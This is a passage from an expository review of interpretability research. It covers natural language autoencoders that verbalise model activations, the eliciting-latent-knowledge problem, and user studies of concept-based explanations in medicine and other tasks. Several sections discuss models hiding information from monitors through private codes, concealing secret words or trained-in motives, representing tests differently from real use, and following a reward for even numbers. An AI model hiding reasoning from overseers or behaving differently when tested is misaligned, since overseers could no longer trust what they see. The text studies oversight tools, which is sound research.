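A question also gives the oracle a clue. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives no question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two more copies of the target model.

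The verbalizer turns an activation into text. It is a full copy of the target model with a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The researchers replace the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt with the activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, denoted z.

The reconstructor turns z back into an activation. It is a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from. After it has read z, a fitted linear formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations:

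L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the mean produced an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore started with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the text, so its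 summaries are educated guesses about the activation. This stage typically brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favors those that lead to a small reconstruction error. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style. The FVE rose to 0.6–0.8.

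The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, since the reconstructor only has to recover the activations from it. In some early runs without the starting summaries, the text became gibberish while the FVE went up. The summaries and the penalty keep the text in English, but they don't ensure that it is correct.

NLAs also take far more compute than probes. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. NLAs are therefore better suited to investigating a few suspicious conversations than to monitoring all of them.

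### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language for no obvious reason. In one conversation, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to be the trigger, because the NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian at earlier tokens, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they looked at, each with a different answer language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

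The descriptions presented the user as someone whose first language wasn't English, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They later found such examples in the data.

This is good evidence for the translator view because the researchers confirmed the lead without relying on the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine a question to an oracle that would have produced the same result. But the lead only had to be roughly right. The faulty data explains why the model connected some English prompts with foreign-language answers, but it doesn't show that the model had the belief about the user's first language that the descriptions implied.

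### Editing the description

To test whether a description captures something the model uses, the researchers edited one. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit, which was the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt activations gave a direction Δ, and they changed the model's activation at that one token to

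h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the edit. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on the rhyme.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so Δ may just have made that word more likely. Another test is harder to explain this way. The prompt asked for a random odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model accordingly, odd answers became more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The result is fragile because the setup didn't seem to work on the public version of the model.

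Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation influences the answer but suggest that the edit may work like adding a line about a penalty to the prompt. That would leave open what the original activation represented.

### Invented details

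NLA descriptions often contain claims that anyone can disprove by looking at the prompt. In the couplet example, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. With the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with only 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims about finer details.

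Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes rather than single claims. Its researchers also give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, since true claims recur more often. This is sensible for generating hypotheses, but it wouldn't help a radiologist much. To correct a grade, she needs details such as whether the spur is on the inner or outer side of the knee, and a theme like "degenerative changes in a knee" doesn't include them.

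*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) helps explain why training doesn't remove the errors. Dingeto took descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed one claim at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a detectable effect, though the true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words made it much worse, so it seems to depend mostly on the gist. Probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the gist, which suggests that many details weren't in the activation. The verbalizer apparently fills them in, and training barely penalizes wrong guesses.

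### Changing the starting summaries

If the loss doesn't reward truth, any truth in the descriptions may come largely from Claude's starting summaries. Researchers tested this by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on altered summaries. In one version, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 12% of training, presumably because it never varied and took up space without helping the reconstructor. In another version, Claude expressed love of Carthage throughout the summaries, and this also disappeared almost completely.

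In another version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement about the text false. The table compares the NLA trained on these false statements with one trained on normal summaries, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Starting summaries | FVE before | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

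The NLA that started from falsehoods learned to reconstruct activations almost as well as the normal one, although more than 99% of its claims were false. The normal NLA's claims became less truthful as its reconstructions improved. Training evidently removes statements that carry no information about the activation, but it can keep false statements that are informative.

One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, even when it made up everything else, and the last word reveals a lot about the activation. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

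Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and a more capable model probably makes a better translator. Descriptions from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 contain far more true claims, even though its FVE is only 0.61. But that also means an overseer can't use the FVE to decide how much to trust a description.

### Looking for hidden codes

A private code would be worse than careless errors, because the reconstructor would decode the words differently from how a person reads them. Similarly, the word "lack" made Gemma write shorter answers for no reason a person could see.

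Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewriting the descriptions. If the information lay in unusual word choices or in the order of the points, paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French should ruin the reconstruction. All three lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training.

Dingeto did find codes, using small artificial models and texts built from templates so that the true content was always known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that hadn't trained with the verbalizer, the false wording lost most of its effect, while true claims kept theirs.

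A paraphrase might not expose such a code. If "silver" always stood for "gold", a faithful paraphrase would still mention silver, and the reconstructor would still decode it as gold. So the tests on Claude's NLAs are stronger evidence against codes in style and word order than against codes in content. They would be worth repeating with an independent reconstructor.

### Telling a true description from a false one

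Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes identification, or working out which activation a description belongs to, from discrimination, or telling a true description of an activation from a false one. Training a natural language autoencoder rewards identification, but an overseer needs to be able to tell whether a description is true.

The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, with its reconstructor standing in for the overseer. The reconstructor turns a candidate description c into an activation ĥ(c), and the description's score is

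cos(ĥ(c), h) = ĥ(c)·h / (‖ĥ(c)‖ ‖h‖),

which is 1 when the rebuilt activation points in exactly the same direction as the real one. For each of 40 conversations, the NLA's own description competed against eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons.

For the discrimination test, another language model changed one claim in each description and little else, in one case replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original description won 60.2% of the comparisons with the altered version, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. Guessing would give 50%, which is within the 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with no ability to discriminate.

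The angles between the real and rebuilt activations show why. On average, the activation rebuilt from the original description was already about 22 degrees from the real one. A false claim increased this error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees. The score therefore fell more for a true description in new words than for a false one in nearly the same words.

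The test was easier than an overseer's task in one respect, because it compared the reconstructor's output with the real activation, which a human overseer never sees. But Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original descriptions were true. NLAs for this model invent many details, so some of the comparisons were probably between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, such as whether a user asked about trademarks, which an overseer can check for herself. Claims about what a model plans or intends matter more to her, but there are no known correct answers to test them against.

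Šekrst and Geld illustrate the problem by imagining an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the part about the words, so the part about softening bad news, which is what an overseer would want to know, could be false with little effect on the score. They add that Anthropic's advice to confirm findings by other methods is hardest to follow where it matters most, such as when a model deceives people strategically.

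Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a partial way around this for claims that a model represents its situation as a test. They couldn't observe that representation directly, so they changed conditions that should affect it. The NLA's descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety and capability tests than in ordinary use. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often or as often as before. Steering the model's activations towards or away from "being tested" also had the expected effect.

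Šekrst and Geld object that a model would produce the same pattern if it merely registered something artificial about the prompt. They are right that this does not amount to a belief. Still, someone deciding how much to trust a safety test would want to know that the model represents the test differently from real use.

### Translating the model or simulating a person

The worry that a translator might learn to give the answers people expect is older than these tools. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the plans by the predicted video. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, but people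 watching the video would not see it.

One remedy is to train a "reporter" that uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply training answers only for cases they understand. In those cases, two very different reporters would give the same answers: a direct translator, which converts what the system represents into human terms, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

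| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | yes | yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | no | yes |

The training data can only include situations like the first two, so both reporters have the same loss and training could produce either. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

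Activation oracles face much the same problem, since researchers train them on questions whose answers they already know. NLAs have a version of it because the starting summaries contain what Claude would guess from reading the text. But reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for including anything else that helps rebuild the activation. If the activation contained information about a faked video, a pure human simulator would leave it out and get a worse score. This is the best reason to hope that an NLA will reveal things that a reporter trained on human answers would miss.

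However, the reward depends on getting the information across to the reconstructor, whether or not the text states it plainly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a similar safeguard could fail. That safeguard rewards reporters whose answers change with the system's internal state. A reporter could earn the reward without translating the state, by using it as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video. Similarly, an NLA could signal that the video is fake through some harmless detail about the vault that only the reconstructor could decode.

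Current NLAs convey some things that nobody could guess from the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had an NLA describe how the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word differed from those of the original models. They recovered the word for most of the trained models. NLAs have also helped auditors find a motive deliberately trained into a model, raising their success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. In both cases, the researchers could recognise a correct description because they knew what the models were hiding.

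Dingeto proposes a check for cases where nobody knows whether the translator's description is true. While the target model trains, small extra predictors push it to keep chosen facts in a form that probes can read. An overseer can then compare the description with a probe's output. On a language model with 160 million parameters, the probe ranked the NLA's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, so the check needs the kind of fixed concept list that the translator was supposed to make unnecessary.

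## Do people decide better with concepts they can read and edit?

A fixed list of familiar concepts may leave things out, but researchers can easily test it with people by showing them the list, letting them correct it, and counting how often they decide correctly. For several years, however, most research on concept edits used simulated people instead of real ones.

In simulations, correcting a model's concept values improved its predictions. Koh and colleagues' oracle reduced the error in knee grades by replacing predicted findings with the recorded ones. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar simulation on cancer images, in which true concept values raised the diagnostic AUROC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. But these simulations supplied the correct values, whereas a radiologist has to find the wrong ones herself and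 then decide whether to accept the model's new answer.

### Four kinds of support

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 people recruited online. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate. In the other, 342 judged whether each photograph showed a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow.

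Each person was in one of four groups and classified ten items. The first group had no support. The second had label-only support, meaning they saw only the model's answer. The third group also saw six boxes, one for each concept, coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. The fourth group could also click a box to reverse its value, and the model then recomputed its answer.

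For emails, the concepts that counted towards fraud were a problem alert, time pressure and a request to open an attachment. Those that counted towards a legitimate message were an update notification, an operational tone and a request for a reply. For birds, a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides pointed to Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest pointed to the Savannah sparrow.

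The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. They warned participants that it could make mistakes, but never told them whether an answer was correct. They also removed the senders' addresses from the emails. A suspicious address is a strong sign of fraud but wasn't among the model's concepts, and people could have relied on it instead of the boxes. Removing it makes the comparison cleaner, but probably also makes the concepts look more useful than they would be in a real inbox.

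### Concepts compared with a bare label

The table gives the share of correct answers. The last row is what someone would have scored by accepting every answer from the model.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Readable concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Accepting every label | 80% | 80% |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none. On birds, readable and editable concepts were significantly better than no support, but the label alone was not. The difference between concepts and label-only support was not significant in either experiment, so these results don't show that concepts help more than the label alone.

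These results don't show that concepts are useless either. On birds, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high with editable concepts as with the label alone, but the uncorrected 95% interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.1, which is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or none at all. The improvement over simply accepting the model's answer was only about three percentage points.

For oversight, the emails the model got wrong matter most. On those, people with readable concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The difference was just significant (p = 0.047 after correction for 12 comparisons). The model got only two emails in ten wrong, so a 13-point gain on them adds less than three points to the overall score. People with no support did about as well on the emails the model got wrong as people with readable concepts. The concepts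 may therefore have protected people from a misleading label without helping them understand the email better.

The bird experiment did not repeat this result. On birds the model got wrong, readable concepts made almost no difference compared with the label alone. Estimates from the rounded averages put accuracy on these birds at about 69% with no support, 60% with editable concepts, and 50% to 55% in the other two groups. None of these differences was significant, but they give no sign that concepts made people better at catching the model's errors than they were with no support. Most of the benefit on birds came from the eight the model got right, where support helped people avoid their own mistakes. Accuracy on those was 74% with no support, 85% with the label, and 89% to 90% with concepts.

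Exclusions may have hidden some of the benefit in the bird experiment. The researchers excluded 38% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those who failed were in the group with no support. The people who remained in that group were probably more attentive than average, which would make support look less helpful than it was.

### What people edited

People were more likely to change a concept's value when the model had got it wrong. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

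Even a small rate of unnecessary edits matters, because most values are right to begin with. Suppose the model gets one of the six concepts wrong on every item. Over ten items, a person sees 10 wrong values and 50 right ones. An oracle would change only the 10 wrong values. At the edit rates for birds, the person would change 3.3 wrong values and 2.5 right ones, and at the rates for emails, 2.2 wrong values and 4.5 right ones. Some of these changes would be experiments, since a second click restored the original value.

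People classified 88% of birds correctly when they had made at least one edit and 79% when they hadn't. Edits were not associated with better decisions on emails, where the figures were 82% and 83%.

The results probably differed because edits could improve the bird model far more. When the researchers gave the two models the true values of all six concepts, the bird model's accuracy on test images rose from 81.4% to 100%, while the email model's rose only from 92.3% to about 93%. Even an overseer who corrected every concept would therefore have left most of the email model's errors in place, because six concepts about tone and content don't fully determine whether an email is a fraud.

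Wrong concept values may also lead people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, people who could read the concepts but not edit them seemed less likely to accept a correct label when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could edit them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant by itself, so the evidence is weak.

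### People who never clicked

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email experiment and 30 of 86 in the bird experiment). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on birds with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for label-only support (p = 0.049). This is the main evidence that a CBM can help people more than an unexplained answer.

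But this comparison isn't fair, because people who choose to click on boxes are probably more motivated than those who don't, and nobody removed the less motivated people from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection can't explain the whole effect, because leaving out the same kind of participant in the email experiment didn't produce a comparable improvement.

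Their supplementary tables make this reply less convincing. On birds, leaving out the people who never edited raised the odds of a correct answer from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of people with no support. On emails, it raised them from 1.65 to 2.04 times, even though editing an email did not measurably help people classify it. One would expect that increase if people who edit are also more careful in general.

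A comparison within the group that edited is more persuasive. Among people who made at least one edit in the bird experiment, the odds of a correct answer were 2.9 times as high on birds where they edited something as on birds where they didn't. Differences in motivation between people can't easily explain this. However, participants chose which birds to edit, and may have chosen those whose features were easiest to see. Researchers could settle the question by requiring edits on randomly chosen items.

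Editing concepts also slightly lowered people's opinion of the model. In both experiments, people who had edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the model could do the task better than a novice. The model did do better, getting 80% right compared with 73% to 76% for unaided participants. Seeing a model's mistakes in detail can apparently lead people to underrate it.

### Better concepts without better answers

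Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested CBMs with twelve clinicians who had expertise in dermatology. Each clinician looked at ten images and decided whether each one showed a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70% of these images correctly. Every clinician could adjust the concepts with sliders, and half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

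The researchers also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with a CBM that suggested moves. Its concepts described the cards, including the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Some players had a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time on test data, while others had one that did so 81.3% of the time, because the researchers had trained the second model on aces and sevens drawn in a different style.

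Few edits changed what the model recommended. Seven of the 12 clinicians made a total of 93 edits, and 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. Of the 52 Blackjack players who could edit, 23 made edits, and 29 of their 243 edits changed the suggested move. The clinicians' edits and the edits to the less accurate Blackjack model generally left the concept values more accurate or about as accurate as before. But the clinicians' edits mostly failed to improve the model's diagnoses, and edits to the more accurate Blackjack model made its suggestions worse. Only the less accurate Blackjack model sometimes gave better suggestions after edits.

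Better concepts can fail to produce better answers for several reasons. The simplest is that a correction changes the score without moving it past the threshold. Two errors can also cancel out, so that correcting only one makes the answer worse. Take the earlier predictor of severe osteoarthritis, with score = 1.5 × spur + 2 × narrowing + 1 × sclerosis − 2.1, and a patient whose osteoarthritis really is severe.

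| | Spur | Narrowing | Sclerosis | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | severe |
| Model's values | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | severe |
| Narrowing corrected | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.1 | not severe |
| Spur corrected too | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | severe |

The model starts with two wrong values and the right answer. When the radiologist corrects the narrowing, two of the three concepts are right, but the answer becomes wrong. It becomes right again only if she also notices the missing spur. On images where the clinicians edited any concepts, they edited between two and three on average, so they may often have stopped with some values still wrong.

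Furby and colleagues favour another possibility, that the model weighs the concepts differently from the expert. A dermatologist may correct a finding that matters a great deal to her diagnosis but barely affects the model's score.

The researchers also classed many edits as adjustments rather than corrections, because they moved a slider part of the way or changed the same concept more than once. This was true of 45 of the clinicians' 93 edits, and of 73 of 84 edits with the accurate Blackjack model, which had hardly any wrong concepts to correct. Someone who moves a slider to see what happens may learn something about the model while making its current answer worse. Bogani and colleagues object that sliders suit yes-or-no concepts badly, since it isn't clear what it means for a dealer's card to be 40% a ten.

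### The missing comparisons

The clinicians made the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time. Those who edited concepts scored 78.6% and those who didn't scored 78.0%, so the study found no evidence that editing helped. But with only 12 people, it could have missed a fairly large benefit.

It also had no clinicians who worked alone, none who saw only the model's diagnosis, and none who could read the concepts but not edit them. So we can't tell whether the model helped the clinicians at all, or whether any help came from its diagnosis, the concepts or the edits. Most of the benefit may come from the prediction alone. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's predictions. It fell to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, but this further drop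 was not statistically significant.

Furby and colleagues suggest that editing the concepts helped clinicians trust the model to the right degree. When clinicians made no edits, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. When they made edits, they agreed with its original answer 65.6% of the time. But clinicians probably edit the concepts when they already doubt the answer. If so, these figures don't show that editing prevents excessive trust.

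The Blackjack study had better controls. Players who could read the concepts chose the best move more often than players who saw only the suggested move: 91.0% versus 84.6% with the accurate model, and 81.4% versus 78.1% with the less accurate one. The difference is significant (p = 0.042) only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that concepts can't do harm. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Each group had only 13 players, and those with the accurate model would have done better by accepting every suggestion. Being able to edit the concepts brought no significant improvement. Everyone also played one game without the model, and accuracy was 74.4%, but this game always came first, so practice could explain some of the later improvement.

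Other studies have involved clinicians, but few fill this gap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six of the studies used concepts, and the median number of clinicians across all 51 was ten. In the strongest concept study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used a CBM for ultrasound scans of fetal growth. The clinicians found one type of explanation, outlines of parts of the image, useful in 72.4% of cases. According to the review, the study explicitly measured whether clinicians understood the explanations and found them useful, but not whether their decisions improved. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that concepts and examples look promising compared with heat maps, but that the studies differ too much for a firm comparison.

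### Concepts as lessons

Concepts might also help people by teaching them to do the task without the model. In *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), people played three scored games alone, then watched or played with an expert program, then played three more games alone. The program explained its moves using concepts such as "blocks an opponent win" and "provides center dominance". Unlike the chess study with AlphaZero, this one taught concepts that people already had words for, and it had control groups.

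Among 75 participants playing Connect 4, those who received concepts improved more than those who received no explanation, only the program's next move, or a comparison of how good each possible move was. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the same approach failed at first. The program acts many times a second, and a typical explanation gave four reasons for firing one engine. Among 105 participants, concepts significantly outperformed the alternatives only when the researchers removed concepts that weren't urgent and grouped repeated actions, as in "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt".

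Bogani and colleagues point out that there were only 15 people in each group and that nobody could edit the concepts. The scoring is also a concern, because Das and colleagues scored players with the reward functions they had used to train the programs, and these rewarded the same things the concepts described. People who heard about centre dominance were in effect told what earned points, so their scores could rise even if they didn't win more games. As with the chess lessons, people who play better may not be better at noticing when the program plays badly.

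### How many concepts people can use

Koh and colleagues' bird CBM had 112 concepts, while Bogani and colleagues used six, partly because of a study in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In it, 125 online workers looked at pictures of places and marked which concepts from a list they could see. The interface added up the weights of the marked concepts for each of four possible answers, such as "bedroom", and the workers guessed which answer the model had given.

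| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per picture | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not asked | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With a longer list of concepts, people took more time and missed more of the concepts present, but didn't get better at predicting the model. Ten example pictures for each answer worked nearly as well and took less time. When the researchers described the trade-off between a short explanation and an accurate one, 82% of the workers chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32 based on these stated preferences, but the workers' ability to recognise concepts had already dropped at 16.

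The workers had no training in the concepts and little reason to care about the pictures. A radiologist who looks for the same ten findings every day could probably handle a longer list, but she would still have to check every finding to catch a wrong one. Missing a concept also does more harm in a CBM than in this study, because the model's answer goes uncorrected.

### When familiar concepts helped

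Bogani and colleagues propose three conditions under which a CBM is more likely to help: people are unsure of the answer, they can easily tell whether a concept is present, and they actually use the controls. Their results fit this proposal, but the evidence is weak. The email and bird tasks differed in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one condition.

The first condition seems to depend more on how difficult a task feels than on how difficult it is. Without support, people were about equally accurate on emails and birds, yet they gave the highest confidence rating to about 28% of emails and only 10% of birds. Someone who feels sure about an email has little reason to study the boxes. This could be a problem with experts, who are often confident. The dermatology clinicians all said they could diagnose skin diseases from images, and they reported giving the model's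 predictions little weight. A list of findings may help a radiologist more on borderline knees, where experts disagree, than on obvious ones.

The bird concepts were probably easier to check than the email concepts. Two of the researchers independently marked which concepts were present in the test items, and they agreed on 90% of the values for birds and 74% for emails. If two people who designed the study disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", a participant can hardly tell whether the model has made a mistake.

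The bird model was also poor at detecting some concepts that people could see. It detected one concept, called "brown crown" in its data, in only 30% of the test images where the concept was present, so people had plenty to correct. Skirzyński and colleagues' simulations suggest that an overseer is most useful in such cases. But the boxes that participants saw called this concept "crested head" and defined it as a raised tuft of feathers, so people looked at shape to correct a model that had learned from labels about colour. Their edits could still help because the researchers used both descriptions as signs of a Savannah sparrow, but with other species the mismatch could have made correct edits harmful.

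As for the third condition, people often leave the controls alone even after being told how to use them. Five of the 12 dermatology clinicians and 29 of the 52 Blackjack players who could edit never did, an even larger share than among the people who classified emails and birds. An interface could ask the overseer about the one or two concepts that a ranking like Shen and colleagues' puts first, instead of waiting for her to explore. This would also keep the list short.

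The email results suggest a fourth condition, that correct concepts must lead to correct answers. A developer can check this before recruiting participants by giving the predictor the true concept values for a set of test cases and counting the errors that remain. If most remain, as with the email model, even an attentive expert will gain little from editing perfectly clear concepts.

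## Do explanations help people notice that a model is wrong?

Most explanations can't be edited. A doctor, for example, reads a list of reasons or looks at a heat map, then decides whether to accept the model's answer. The explanation helps her oversee the model if it leads her to reject more of its wrong answers without also rejecting more of its right ones. Researchers worry most about over-reliance, which means accepting wrong answers. Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because a model that is usually right improves most people's scores even if they never question it.

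### Reasons in a dermatologist's words

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and explains its diagnoses using features dermatologists look for, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion. To train it, fourteen dermatologists labelled these features in 3,611 images. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features that suggest melanoma, which makes it a kind of concept bottleneck model, although users couldn't edit the features it detected.

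The researchers had 116 clinicians diagnose images in three rounds. In the first round, the clinicians worked unaided. In the second, they saw the system's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw the features it had detected and outlines of where they were. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles.

| | Unaided | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
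| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis alone clearly helped. Adding the reasons raised accuracy by less than one point, which was not significant (p = 0.34), but raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. They also agreed with the system more often, including when it was wrong, though the increase on wrong diagnoses could be chance (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points). These figures provide no evidence that the reasons helped clinicians catch the system's mistakes.

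The system's reasons used familiar words, but a clinician would often have given different ones. Chanda and colleagues measured how much two lists of features overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1, where two lists of two features that share one feature score 0.5. The average overlap was 0.27 between a clinician and the system, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image. The system's reasons therefore matched a clinician's about as well as a colleague's did. Clinicians would find their colleagues' reasons odd about as often as the system's, so an odd-looking reason is only a weak sign that the system is wrong.

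Knowing the vocabulary may have helped a little. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained slightly more from the reasons, with a correlation of 0.2. Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when the reasons were added.

A revised system did better, possibly because it showed only the reason it was most confident of, whereas the old one showed every feature it had detected. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the system's diagnosis and later with its reasons as well. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or about half an additional correct diagnosis per person.

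However, the dermatologists always saw the images without reasons first, so a second look might have helped them anyway. The researchers cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but a control group that saw the diagnosis without reasons twice would have shown whether the second look helped. The revised system also predicts the diagnosis separately from the features, so the features it reports could be present in the image without being the reason for its diagnosis. They may have helped by drawing attention to a part of the lesion worth checking, without revealing how the model works.

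### Heat maps from biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested more directly whether explanations help people notice a bad model, in a 2023 experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers deliberately trained some models to be biased, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

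Each clinician read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases unaided, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the areas the model was using. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

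| Model | Answer only | Answer and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

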